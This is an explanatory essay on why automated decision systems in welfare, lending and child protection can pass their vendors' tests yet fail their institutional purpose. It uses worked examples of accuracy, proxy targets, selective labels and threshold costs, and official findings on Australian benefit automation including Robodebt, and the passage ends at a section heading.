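# Weak validation of automated decision systems in finance, insurance and public administration

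## What it means to validate a decision system, and who counts as independent

An automated decision system is software that makes or strongly shapes decisions about people or money. It can be anything from a handful of fixed rules to a machine-learning model. Banks use such systems to approve loans, insurers to decide which treatments to cover, and public agencies to pay benefits or pick out claims for investigation. Validation means checking, with evidence, that a system is fit for its intended use. Validation is weak when only the people who built or sold the system have tested it, or when an outside tester saw too little or had no power to change anything. A weakly validated system can score well on its own measures while working against the purpose the institution bought it for.

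Suppose a benefits agency buys a tool to screen claims for fraud. Each month the tool compares the income a claimant declares with one-twelfth of the yearly income in the tax records, and it flags the claim for investigation if the two differ by more than a set margin. The vendor treats the margin and the test data as trade secrets. The only test result it gives the agency is that the tool is 94.4% accurate.

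### The four cells behind an accuracy figure

To get that number, the vendor ran the tool on claims that investigators had already settled and counted how often it agreed with the investigators. A confusion matrix is a table that splits the results into four counts, two for the kinds of agreement and two for the kinds of disagreement. Say the vendor used 10,000 claims, of which 200 were fraudulent.

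| | Tool flags the claim | Tool does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claim | 120 (true positives) | 80 (false negatives) | 200 |
| Honest claim | 480 (false positives) | 9,320 (true negatives) | 9,800 |
| Total | 600 | 9,400 | 10,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all claims that the tool got right, which here is (120 + 9,320) / 10,000, or 94.4%. When fraud is rare, accuracy mostly reflects how rare it is. A tool that never flagged anyone would score 98% on the same file, because 98% of the claims are honest.

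Two other rates are more useful to the agency. The false positive rate is the share of people who should not be flagged but are, here 480 out of 9,800, or 4.9%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that were rightly flagged, here 120 out of 600, or 20%. The vendor could truthfully advertise that the tool flags fewer than one in twenty honest claimants, and a claimants' lawyer could truthfully reply that four in five of the people under investigation have done nothing wrong. The vendor is dividing the 480 wrongly flagged people by all 9,800 honest claimants, while the lawyer is dividing them by the 600 people flagged.

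Precision also depends on how common fraud is in the file. If the vendor had tested the tool on a file in which half the claims were fraudulent, and it had caught the same 60% of fraud and wrongly flagged the same 4.9% of honest claims, its precision would have been about 92%. In the agency's own offices, where one claim in fifty is fraudulent, it would still be 20%. The agency cannot fill in the right-hand column for its own claims unless it investigates some that the tool let through.

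### Built as specified, or fit for its purpose

The vendor's engineers can verify that the tool meets its specification by feeding it made-up records on either side of the margin and checking that it flags the right ones. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is drafting a standard on testing AI systems, and NIST's *Outline* (2025) defines verification as checking that what the developers produced meets the specifications they were working to. Validation means checking whether the product meets the requirements of its intended use.

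A tool can pass verification completely and still fail validation. Suppose a fruit picker earns her whole year's income between June and September and declares every month honestly. Her declared income will differ from one-twelfth of the yearly total in all twelve months, so the tool will flag her, as specified. Verification cannot reveal this mistake because it is in the specification.

The vendor is not well placed to validate the system because validation, unlike verification, requires knowledge of the use, the context and the buyer's particular needs, according to a NIST outline. The same outline notes that developers understand their model but seldom see how end users work with it, while end users know their own setting but lack the developers' technical insight. The terms are also not fully settled. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework takes its definition of validation from ISO 9000,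 the international standard for quality-management terms, yet NIST, in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), was still inviting comments last August on how to define testing, evaluation, verification and validation.

Validating a system for its "intended use" requires deciding whose intention counts. NIST's example of validation is an organisation checking that a product meets its business needs. That is enough for a firm buying a spelling checker, but a benefits agency has an institutional goal, a purpose to which law, contract or mandate binds it. The agency's goal is to pay eligible people what the statute gives them and to pay nobody else. Its managers may be working to a different target, such as the number of fraud investigations opened each quarter. The vendor gains if the agency renews the contract, and gains more if the price rises with each flag. The 480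 false flags damage the institutional goal, help the managers reach their target, and may add to the vendor's income. A tester who validated the tool against the managers' target would pass it. Misalignment here means the gap between what a system's decisions bring about and the institutional goal, and a tester can find it only by measuring against that goal.

### Still fit, and open to examination

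Validation also goes out of date, so a system needs monitoring, the continuing check that it remains fit. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) explains that AI systems change over their lifetime, so there is no "final version" to validate against. Even a fixed rule can become unfit when circumstances change. If the legislature let claimants report income every three months instead of every month, the agency's tool would start comparing three months' earnings with one-twelfth of a year's and flag nearly everyone with a job, even though its code had not changed. A gap that grows in this way is called drift, whether the cause is in the data, the population, the law or the goal. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the US federal banking regulators issued jointly in April 2026, treats monitoring as watching for changes in products, clients,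 data and market conditions.

An audit is a structured examination of a system, or of the controls around it, against stated criteria, ending in a reported finding. The ISO 9000 definition, which the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA) reproduces in its glossary entry *Audit*, adds that auditors must not be responsible for what they examine. An audit may or may not include validation. According to the Federal Reserve guidance, internal auditors in banks generally judge whether the validators' work was rigorous rather than repeat it.

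What a validation shows depends on its criteria. *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), distinguishes evaluations that check whether a system performs as its maker claims from those that apply criteria independent of those claims. Checking claims has advantages, because the answer tends to be yes or no and consumer-protection law already punishes false claims. But an auditor who checked the claim "94.4% accurate" would have to report that it is true, even if the system were unsuitable for its intended use. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) therefore includes fitness for purpose, in the setting where people will actually use the system, among the things an audit should cover.

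Much of what is called an audit would not meet the ISO definition. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of the literature on auditing how AI components fit together into systems, found that most of the audits it covered lacked an external, independent auditor and over half the documents did not specify the auditor's role.

### Who does the testing

The vendor's engineers are the first to test a system, which has advantages. *Assessing AI* (Bogen 2025), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital-rights group, points out that insiders have the most direct view of a system, can speak frankly with the people who made it, and can act before launch. But insiders also choose the tests, and an organisation left to itself may pick the methods most likely to produce good results and play down bad ones. Its lawyers may also discourage staff from writing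 findings down in case a court later demands them. NTIA similarly found that internal evaluations are currently more mature than independent ones but unlikely to be enough.

A separate internal team, such as a risk or audit department, has most of this access and less at stake in the launch date, but it reports to the same management.

Calling a reviewer "external" does little to establish its independence, and the standard labels conflict. Under ISO 9000, a second-party auditor is someone with an interest in the organisation, such as a customer, so the agency would be one if it audited the vendor. Bogen uses "second party" for a reviewer under contract to the organisation it reviews. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, replace the labels with a scale based on who controls the auditor. It rises from self-review, to a second team in the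 same reporting line, to a separate organisation that the auditee pays, to an auditor whom someone else appoints and pays and who has enforceable rights of access. They place most of today's third-party algorithmic audits on the third step. They devised the scale for AI agents that act with little supervision, but this part of the scale concerns who controls and pays the auditor, so it applies unchanged to the benefits tool.

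### Three tests of independence

For the agency's purposes, independent validation requires reviewers who have no stake in the result and enough access to reach one, and someone who must act on their findings.

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, explains in *Updating Government Auditing Standards* (2024) that auditors should have no personal interest in an audit's outcome. For example, someone enrolled in a small-business loan programme should not audit it. The more common problem is the fee, because an auditor who hopes for more work from the same client, or from others like it, has a reason to soften the findings. Field evidence shows that auditors do this when the firm they inspect pays them.

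Contract terms can reduce the problem. Bogen compares audits of two companies that sell hiring software. HireVue hired an auditing firm and made the report available only under a legal agreement, and the report did not disclose how far the company had influenced the wording. Pymetrics paid academics through a research grant to their university before they delivered any results, gave up the right to edit the findings except to protect proprietary information, and let the researchers publish the contract and the budget. Other scholars still objected to the apparent conflict of interest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which covers developers of the most advanced models, goes further and proposes compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard terms so that companies cannot shop for a friendly auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and auditing.

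Reviewers need enough access to test the system. Journalists and academics with no contract have the least stake in the result, but usually also the least access. They may have only black-box access, meaning they can submit inputs and see outputs but can't see the code, training data or internal records, and they generally arrive after the system is in use. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) argues that data and computing power also determine how much an auditor can test and how confident the findings can be. For the benefits tool, a reviewer with the code could find the one-twelfth rule in an afternoon, but would need the investigators' case files to learn that precision is 20%.

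The reviewer also has to ask where the evidence came from. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence by who could have altered it undetected, so the vendor's own page of results would rank at the bottom. They add that a genuine record may still be incomplete, so each important record should state whether the observation was completed, what population it came from, and what was left out and why. If the vendor had dropped every claim that investigators found hard to settle, the 94.4% would be authentic but would apply only to easy cases.

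Reviewers need the power to force a change, because companies often fail to act on bad results from their own evaluations, according to research that Bogen cites. The US banking regulators address this through "effective challenge", which calls for reviewers with the expertise, independence and standing in the organisation to get a model changed. Outside reviewers need the backing of someone with authority. When a monitor examined fair lending at the online lender Upstart, the monitor and the company reached an impasse over how to decide whether a less discriminatory and equally accurate model existed. Meta's settlement with the US Justice Department over housing advertisements, by contrast, provided for an outside reviewer, gave the government a say in choosing the reviewer, and sent disputes to a court.

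Under the same banking guidance, the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, not on organisational structure. This is a fair point, since an internal team that can halt a system may do more good than a consultancy that can only report its findings. But it is a weaker argument for doing without outsiders, because somebody has to judge how rigorous the review is, and the institution's own management has an interest in the answer.

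Even a reviewer who passes all three tests may add little if they repeat the builder's work. Suppose the vendor and the reviewer each miss a tenth of the faults. If their misses are unrelated, one fault in a hundred escapes both. In general, the share that escapes both is p² + ρp(1 − p), where p is the share that each misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses. At a correlation of one half, 5.5 faults in a hundred escape both. At a correlation of one, ten do, and the second review catches nothing new. Ghanem and Al-Bander use this arithmetic for AI auditors built on the same model as the system they audit, but it holds for any pair of reviewers. A reviewer who reuses the vendor's test file pushes the correlation towards one. Misses can also be correlated when different people do the work. In a classic experiment that Ghanem and Al-Bander recount, 27 versions of a program, written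 separately to one specification, failed together far more often than would be expected by chance.

### Secrecy, complexity and missing records

A system is opaque when outsiders cannot see how it works or how it was tested. Opacity has different causes, which call for different remedies.

Secrecy about a decision system is a choice, so law or contract can remove it. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) gives the example of New York City's school admissions lottery, where officials defend keeping the process from parents partly by calling it a trade secret and partly by arguing that parents would game it. The paper objects that such defences stress the drawbacks of disclosure and often ignore its benefits to society. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) lists compulsory disclosure, access for auditors, and exceptions to trade-secret protection for reviews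 in the public interest as remedies. The benefits agency could have written access for auditors into its purchase contract.

A decision system can still be hard to understand after a reviewer has seen every document. *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) summarises the scholar Jenna Burrell's distinction between most people's lack of the skills to read an algorithm and the difficulty that even experts have in interpreting some machine-learning models. Training helps with the first problem. For the second, a reviewer may learn more by comparing the system's outputs with what later happened than by reading the model.

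Missing records are the least discussed of these causes and can be the hardest to fix. NTIA asks whether a system was documented well enough throughout its life for an evaluator to answer the other questions. If nobody at the agency recorded why the margin was set as it was, or how each investigation ended, a court order can't recover that information, and the agency can only start keeping records now and wait for them to accumulate.

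Secrecy and missing records have nothing to do with machine learning, and the agency's tool uses none. It makes one comparison and applies one margin. The US banking guidance leaves most software of this kind outside its definition of a model, which excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based processes with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. That definition is too narrow for deciding what to validate, because a fixed rule can flag the wrong people as consistently as a neural network can, and several of the best-documented failures of automated decision-making came from fixed rules.

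## How a system can pass its tests and fail its purpose

An owner can test a system honestly, report the result accurately and still not notice that the system works against its purpose. This can happen in at least five ways. The system may predict the wrong thing. The owner may know the outcomes of only some decisions. The people in the test may differ from the people the system will make decisions about. The decisions may change the outcomes that the owner later uses to score them. The law may also change without a matching change to the code.

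*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) provides a framework that covers most of these. It takes the idea of validity from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to ask whether a test of social intelligence, for instance, measures anything more than mental alertness. An algorithm is valid in this sense if it predicts what people think it predicts. The paper puts validity before fairness and other values, because it is hard to judge whether a system treats people fairly without knowing what it predicts.

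Threats to validity can be divided into three groups. Attribute misalignment means that the inputs have no plausible connection with the outcome, as when developers claim to predict criminality from photographs of faces. Target misalignment means that the algorithm predicts something other than what its designers intended. Population misalignment means that the data do not represent the people the system will make decisions about. An outsider can often spot bad inputs by reading a list of them, but a system with the wrong target or population can still produce excellent test results.

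### A proxy in place of the goal

Institutions often cannot observe what they care about, so they measure something else. A hospital has no direct record of the quality of its care, so it counts readmissions, and a college counts graduations as a measure of academic success. When a system predicts or optimises such a measure in place of the goal, the measure is its proxy target. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses the term proxy-construct mismatch for the gap between the proxy target and the goal.

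The owner tests the system by comparing its predictions with the proxy, so the test can't measure how far the proxy is from the goal, which is not in the data. For example, judges who decide whom to release before trial want to know who would commit a crime, but developers have trained tools for them on records of re-arrest. As Coston and colleagues point out, police arrest people of different races at different rates even for crimes that those groups commit at similar rates. The tool therefore learns partly to predict whom the police will arrest, and a test against arrest records counts those predictions as correct. Collecting more arrest records would only make it better at predicting arrests.

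Developers also have a reason to prefer targets that are easy to predict. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025) reports interviews with fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare about how they turn a vague concept into a target. They wanted a target that was valid, but also simple, predictable, portable and affordable, and they might replace one that fell short on any of these criteria. Replacing a target that is hard to predict can raise the test score because the system is now predicting something easier. Fifteen interviews cannot show how common this is, and none of the interviewees worked in lending or benefits, but a vendor who has to report a high score to a buyer has the same reason to choose an easier target.

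Some goals have several parts, and a system may predict only one of them. For example, staff on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports to investigate, and they worry about both immediate danger and neglect over years. A tool that predicts only immediate danger may do well on its own test but still be a poor guide to which reports to investigate.

One check is whether the scores also predict a second measure of the same goal. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores reports of child maltreatment, was trained to predict whether the authorities would remove a child from home. Its developers then found that children with high scores were also more likely to need hospital treatment for an injury later. This is better evidence than the removal figures alone, because the welfare agency does not decide which children a hospital treats. The second measure may still have the same defects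 as the first.

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) also proposes testing whether the algorithm predicts something it should not, such as race, gender or a different outcome from the intended one. The paper warns that the result of testing against a single proxy depends heavily on which proxy the tester picks, and that an algorithm may pass such a test even if it is highly predictive of the forbidden quantity. For the benefits tool, a reviewer could check whether the flags track seasonal work more closely than they track fraud.

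Coston and colleagues also suggest a check that needs no data. Before building anything, the people responsible write down the question they would ask an oracle who knew the future, such as "Will this child suffer harm or neglect in the next year?" They then list the outcomes in their records and describe where each would differ from the oracle's answer. For instance, someone may make a new report to the hotline when no harm has occurred, and harm may go unreported. The procedure is only a sketch that Coston and colleagues had not yet studied with practitioners, and they say that it cannot by itself justify using an algorithm. It also depends on candid answers from people who may already want the system.

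The gap between proxy and goal can widen once people's rewards depend on the proxy. The economist Charles Goodhart described this in 1975, in the context of monetary policy, and *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, applies his point to AI oversight. It cites Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and changed how the car ran during them. A benefits agency whose managers work to a target for investigations opened can similarly meet the target while failing its purpose, even without deceit.

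### Outcomes known only for some people

Suppose a lender's scoring system approves 6,000 of 10,000 applicants, and 95% of those borrowers repay. The lender can truthfully report that the system picks good borrowers, but it doesn't know whether the 4,000 people it refused would have repaid, because nobody lent them any money. This is the problem of selective labels, in which the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. The lender's records are consistent with any repayment rate among all applicants from 57%, if none of the 4,000 would have repaid and every refusal was right, to 97%, if all of them would have repaid and every refusal was a mistake.

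The lender can estimate how many refused applicants would have repaid by approving some of them at random. If it lends to 200 and 150 repay, the estimated repayment rate is 75%. The standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200), or about 3 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 69% to 81%. About 3,000 of the 4,000 refused applicants would probably have repaid, and the repayment rate among all applicants is about 87%. The test leaves the lender with 50 bad loans. The choice has to be random because if loan officers picked the 200 most promising applicants, the result would not apply to the rest of the refused group.

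Few lenders approve applications at random, but Monedo, an online lender, did so with small loans in Spain. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses 1,967 of these applications, including many that Monedo would normally have refused. Borrowers were behind for at least three months in a row on 66% of the randomly approved loans, compared with 39% of the loans Monedo had accepted in the usual way.

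They then measured the error in the usual test. Lenders often judge a scoring system by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen bad borrower as riskier than a randomly chosen good one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The scoring system's AUC was about 0.80 on the random sample, but estimates based only on accepted applicants were typically off by 0.12.

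Kozodoi and colleagues got much closer by giving each refused applicant a simulated outcome. They drew each outcome at random according to the risk an existing scoring system had assigned, repeated the draw many times and averaged the results. The typical error fell to 0.01. Three of the five researchers worked at Monedo during the research, and the data come from one lender in a high-risk part of the market, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to a high-street bank. But the random sample gave them a true answer to check against, which most studies of this problem lack.

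The gap can grow if a lender keeps retraining its system on the borrowers the system chose. In a simulation of 500 such rounds, Kozodoi and colleagues found that the usual test predicted a bad-loan rate of about 1.4% among the safest-looking applicants, but the rate among new applicants the system ranked safest was about 21%.

Selective labels also make it hard to compare a new system with the people it would replace. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting this problem as a consultant to a company that made very small loans. When the software and a loan officer disagreed about an applicant, the repayment record could show which of them was right only if the officer had approved the loan, because refused applicants had nothing to repay. If the new system would approve 1,000 of the 4,000 people refused in the example above,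 the lender has no outcomes for those 1,000, the people for whom the change matters most.

*Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) proves that even unlimited records of the same kind can leave a predictor's worst losses undetermined, because different hidden outcomes would produce exactly the same records. An analyst can still calculate a range for those losses by assuming a limit on how far the hidden cases differ from the visible ones.

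In the lending example, setting that limit too low would overstate how many refused applicants would repay. The odds of default among approved borrowers are 1 to 19. An analyst who knew nothing else about the applicants, and assumed that the odds among the refused were at most twice as high, would conclude that at least 90% of the refused would repay. The estimate from the random loans is 75%, which means the odds of default are 1 to 3, more than six times those among approved borrowers. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) likewise gives ranges instead of single figures, because past decisions may have depended on unrecorded factors.

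Collecting some of the missing outcomes narrows the range, by an amount that depends on which ones are collected. Mansouri took loans with known repayments, hid some of the outcomes and then revealed about 16% of the hidden ones. Revealing the cases that contributed most to the uncertainty removed a median of 61% of it, compared with 16% for cases chosen at random. However, the targeted method relies on the assumed limit being right, an assumption that the random loans in the lending example don't need.

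Most institutions that ration or investigate see outcomes for only some of their cases. Courts see re-arrests only among defendants they release, child welfare agencies see removals from home only after an investigation, and insurers see refusals overturned only when patients appeal.

### A test population unlike the live one

An owner who knows every outcome may still have tested the system on the wrong people. Suppose a fraud-detection system has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning it flags 80% of fraudulent claims, and a specificity of 75%, meaning it leaves 75% of honest claims unflagged. The vendor tests it on a file in which half the claims are fraudulent, and the agency then uses it where a tenth are. As with the benefits tool, precision falls when fraud is rarer in live use than in the test file, but accuracy may hardly change.

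| 10,000 claims | Half are fraudulent | A tenth are fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 4,000 | 800 |
| Honest claims flagged | 1,250 | 2,250 |
| Precision | 76% | 26% |
| Accuracy | 77.5% | 75.5% |

Precision falls by 50 percentage points but accuracy by only two, so an agency that monitored only accuracy would barely notice the problem. If p is the share of claims that are fraudulent, precision is 0.8p / (0.8p + 0.25(1 − p)). A buyer who knows the system's sensitivity and specificity can calculate its precision at any office from that office's share of fraudulent claims.

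That calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but they may change. A file of settled cases may contain mostly blatant frauds, and the system may find subtle ones harder to detect. Error rates may also differ between groups without the test file showing it. Coston and colleagues cite a study of New York City's stop-and-frisk records in which a model had equal error rates across groups among people the police had stopped, but not among all city residents. In their own earlier work on lending, tests on approved applicants understated the disparities among all applicants.

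*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) lists a mismatch between training data and live use among the recurring flaws of systems that base decisions about people on predictions. An agency can create this mismatch by training a model on its own past investigations, as Amsterdam did with its welfare-fraud model, and a lender can create it by using one country's loan-default model in another. Some mismatch is unavoidable because models learn from past data and are used for future decisions, so testers have to ask how large it is.

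One common remedy is reweighting, which gives more weight to test cases that resemble the live population. It works only if the records contain everything that affects both who is in the test file and how their cases turn out. At Monedo, reweighting estimated the true AUC slightly less accurately than ignoring the refused applicants did, although it did better on two measures that reflect the higher cost of a bad loan. Reweighting also can't supply information about kinds of people who are entirely absent from the file.

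### Decisions that change the outcome

Suppose a child-welfare agency investigated 1,000 reports with similar features and offered the families help, and 100 of the children still came to harm. Without that help, 400 would have. A model trained on these records gives such reports a 10% risk, and it passes its owner's test because the observed rate is also 10%. If the agency then relies on the low score and stops investigating such reports, 400 children in the next 1,000 such reports will come to harm.

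The model accurately predicted what happened to families who received help, but the hotline staff needed to know what would happen without it. According to Coston and colleagues, this is why a model trained on observed outcomes can screen out the families most likely to benefit. An analyst can instead estimate the risk under the decision the agency is considering, if the records include everything that influenced both the original decision and the outcome. Otherwise the analyst can only estimate a range for that risk.

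Decisions can also make a prediction come true. *Against Predictive Optimization* gives the example of a court that sets higher bail because a tool predicts reoffending, when higher bail can make reoffending more likely. The tool's owner then counts the reoffence as a correct prediction. Similarly, if the benefits agency closed a flagged claim as fraudulent whenever the claimant failed to answer a letter within four weeks, some honest claimants would miss the deadline. The agency would record them as confirmed frauds, and the tool's measured precision would rise.

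People also respond to a system once they know how it works. Applicants who learn that a lender marks them down for having several credit cards may cancel some of them without becoming any more likely to repay. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies this together with the problem of missing outcomes. In its model, a lender publishes a scoring rule and applicants adapt to it. The lender sees every application but learns the outcomes only for applicants it accepts, who are those scoring above a threshold. Each new test therefore uses people who adapted to the previous rule and were accepted under it.

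A prediction that escapes all these problems may still do no good if the institution has nothing useful to offer the people it identifies.

### A law that changes while the code does not

To keep their payments, Australian job seekers must complete tasks such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. Until April 2022, the law required the decision-maker to reduce or cancel the payment of anyone in the final penalty stage who had persistently failed to complete these tasks without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may" in the law. From then on, officials also had to consider whether the penalty suited the person's circumstances, for instance if someone had missed a morning appointment but turned up later the same day.

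The software continued to cancel a job seeker's payment automatically, as it had since 2018, when an official recorded that the person had no reasonable excuse for a third failure. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that these cancellations were unlawful. They affected 964 people, whose ordinary payments were already below a common estimate of the poverty line.

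The error passed through every quality check at both responsible agencies. Before each release, the employment department tested whether the code matched its business rules and had no unintended effects. But the department had not updated its procedures to reflect the new law, so software that followed the old procedures would pass. Services Australia, which makes the payments, had a checking system meant to find decisions that legislation did not support. The Ombudsman thought this system was unlikely to have caught the error, because the agency assumed that the automatic cancellations were lawful.

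In April 2021, when the bill was still a draft, Services Australia asked what removing "must" would mean and told the department that it was "critically important" to meet about this and other points. The department replied that the bill was meant to support existing processes, not change them, and the Ombudsman found no sign that Services Australia pressed the matter further. Within the department, the policy team thought the lawyers understood the automation, while the lawyers thought the policy team understood what the amendment implied.

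External lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023, while advising the department on something else, and the department took almost ten more months to pause the cancellations. The Ombudsman reconstructed this from internal emails and the agencies' own answers, so the case is unusually direct evidence of how a check can fail. The lawyers found the fault by comparing the practice with the statute, whereas the internal testers had compared the software with the department's own rules.

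### Who pays for each kind of error

The owners discussed so far misunderstood what their systems do. An owner can also understand a system fully and still use it against the institution's goal, because its errors harm other people rather than the owner.

A system that gives each claim a probability of fraud, p, needs a threshold above which the agency flags the claim. Let c_FP be the cost of flagging an honest claim (a false positive) and c_FN the cost of missing a fraudulent one (a false negative). Flagging a claim has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

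p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

Suppose a false flag causes society a loss of 4 units, counting the claimant's lost income and distress and the investigator's time, and a missed fraud causes a loss of 1. A claim should then be flagged only if its probability of fraud is above 4/5, or 0.8. But suppose the agency bears only 0.25 units of the loss from a false flag, the claimant bears the other 3.75, and the agency bears the whole loss from a missed fraud. The agency's best threshold is then 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. On average, flagging claims with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 benefits the agency and harms society. Even if the agency bore 1 unit of the loss from a false flag, its threshold would be only 0.5.

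Readers cannot tell from an accuracy figure which threshold the agency chose. Suppose that, of 10,000 claims, 200 have a 90% probability of fraud, 1,000 have a 50% probability and 8,800 have a 1% probability, and that these probabilities are exactly right. Flagging only the first group gives an expected accuracy of 93.92%, and so does flagging the first two groups, although the second policy flags 1,000 more claims, about 500 of them legitimate.

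| | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged | 200 | 1,200 |
| Honest claims flagged | 20 | 520 |
| Frauds missed | 588 | 88 |
| Accuracy | 93.9% | 93.9% |
| Cost to the agency | 593 | 218 |
| Cost to society | 668 | 2,168 |

Lowering the threshold results in 500 fewer missed frauds and 500 more false flags. Accuracy stays the same because it weights all errors equally, but the agency's costs fall by more than half and society's costs more than triple. Both columns use the same model, so a vendor could validate its probabilities thoroughly without examining the choice of threshold. A reviewer has to ask what the threshold is, who set it and who pays for each kind of error.

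D'Amour points out that bad loans mainly hurt the lender, who can see them, while wrongful refusals mainly hurt the applicants, and the lender can't see those. If a bad loan loses nine times what a good one earns, the lender should refuse anyone whose probability of default is above 10%. The 4,000 refused applicants in the earlier example had an average probability of about 25%, so refusing them as a group made financial sense for the lender even though about three in four would have repaid.

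The figures of 4 and 1 are invented, and no formula can supply the real ones. A legislature, more than a statistician, should decide how many missed frauds are worth one wrongly accused claimant. But any threshold implies an answer, even if nobody wrote it down.

### Testing the model and testing the deployment

The threshold is one of several things an institution adds to a model after the vendor has tested it. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) turns this observation into a general argument about AI. The paper is about language models, but the core of its argument applies to any decision system.

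One paper describes a deployed system's behaviour as B = f(M, S, C). M is the model. S is the scaffolding around it, such as the instructions it receives, the tools it can use and the screen that users see. C is the context, which includes the users, the task and the arrangements for oversight. If S and C can vary, M alone does not determine B. The paper gives the example of two clinics that use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One passes each question straight to the model and shows its first answer. The other requires the model to ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. The two systems behave differently, and no test of the model alone could show the difference.

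The same holds for the benefits tool. In one office, a flag might prompt a caseworker to telephone the claimant, while in another it might stop the payment that day. The vendor's accuracy figure would be the same for both offices, but an honest claimant who was flagged would lose the rent money only in the second.

Vishwarupe and colleagues support the argument with two studies. In one, coders examined 16 published tests of language models and recorded what each measured. None measured whether the system helped users check its answers, and only one addressed, even in part, whether users could steer how the model worked.

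The other study tested three models with four kinds of scaffolding and collected 180 transcripts. Coders who did not know which scaffolding was in use scored from 0 to 2 how well each answer helped the user verify it. Instructions to support verification raised the average for Claude Opus 4.7 from 0.42 to 2.00, while GPT-4o stayed at 0.33 with every kind of scaffolding. A result for one model may therefore not hold for another model with the same scaffolding.

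The argument from B = f(M, S, C) is logically sound, and the experiment shows that scaffolding can matter a great deal, but neither study measured harm in a real deployment. The scoring scheme comes from research on how people interact with computers, and Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that researchers from another tradition would have looked for other gaps. They still consider tests of models useful evidence about the model, and such tests are easier to repeat and to compare across laboratories. But they think developers should not use those results to make claims about the deployment.

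One practical objection is that organisations already track what users do, run trials that compare two versions of a product, and watch operational figures, so they may not need outside researchers to tell them how a live system behaves. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge this measurement, but reply that figures such as clicks, response times and completed tasks show whether a system meets the operator's goals, not whether it serves the people using it. They think the objection is better put as a call for the field to standardise what practitioners already do, which they support.

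Their reply is strongest where the operator's interests differ from the institutional goal. The benefits agency could track investigations opened and money recovered every day, and both figures would look better at a threshold of 0.2 than at 0.8. The reply is weaker where the operator bears the loss. A bank that tracks defaults on its live loans is measuring something that matters to its depositors and its managers, although it sees defaults only among the people it lent to.

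Organisations may also do less of this monitoring than the objection assumes. According to Issues in Science and Technology, NIST consulted experts from government, industry and universities and reported in March 2026 that testing before release had become increasingly sophisticated. It also reported that monitoring after release remained underdeveloped, without settled methods or even common terms.

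## Government benefit systems: what official inquiries found

The benefits agency with the one-twelfth rule is invented, but real agencies have used similar rules. Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government spread people's yearly income evenly over the year and used the result to demand repayment of benefits. Michigan's unemployment agency did much the same with quarterly income. Commissions, ombudsmen and courts have since reconstructed how these and other benefit systems went wrong. Some of these bodies can compel officials to hand over emails and legal advice that outside researchers would not normally see.

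### Robodebt: a year's income spread over fortnights

Australian law sets unemployment benefits fortnight by fortnight. People report their earnings for each fortnight, and the payment falls as earnings rise. If someone reports too little, the Department of Human Services (now Services Australia) may recover the overpayment.

The department could get yearly earnings from the tax office, but a yearly figure doesn't show in which fortnights a person earned the money. In 2016, after a 2015 trial, the government launched a system soon nicknamed Robodebt. According to InnovationAus' *ServicesAus' tech systems made robodebt worse*, the system averaged each person's yearly income, compared the average with what the person had reported, and automatically sent a "please explain" notice if the two differed. The recipient then had to prove that there was no debt.

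A hypothetical casual worker earns $2,600 a fortnight for ten fortnights of the year and nothing in the other sixteen, when she claims benefits. To keep the sums simple, the benefit in this example is $500 a fortnight, reduced by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above $100 in that fortnight. She earns $26,000 over the year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight.

| Each fortnight on benefits | What happened | What averaging assumes |
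|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due | $500 | $50 |
| Benefit received | $500 | $500 |
| Overpayment | $0 | $450 |

Over sixteen fortnights the averaged figures produce a debt of $7,200, although she reported everything correctly and owes nothing.

Averaging can also hide real overpayments. Suppose another worker claims benefits all year, earns $200 every second fortnight and never declares it. The agency has overpaid him $50 in each of those fortnights, but his average is $100 a fortnight, which does not reduce the benefit, so the software finds no debt. The method works reliably only for people with steady earnings, but people who move in and out of casual work are among those most likely to need the benefit.

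### The checks that Robodebt passed or avoided

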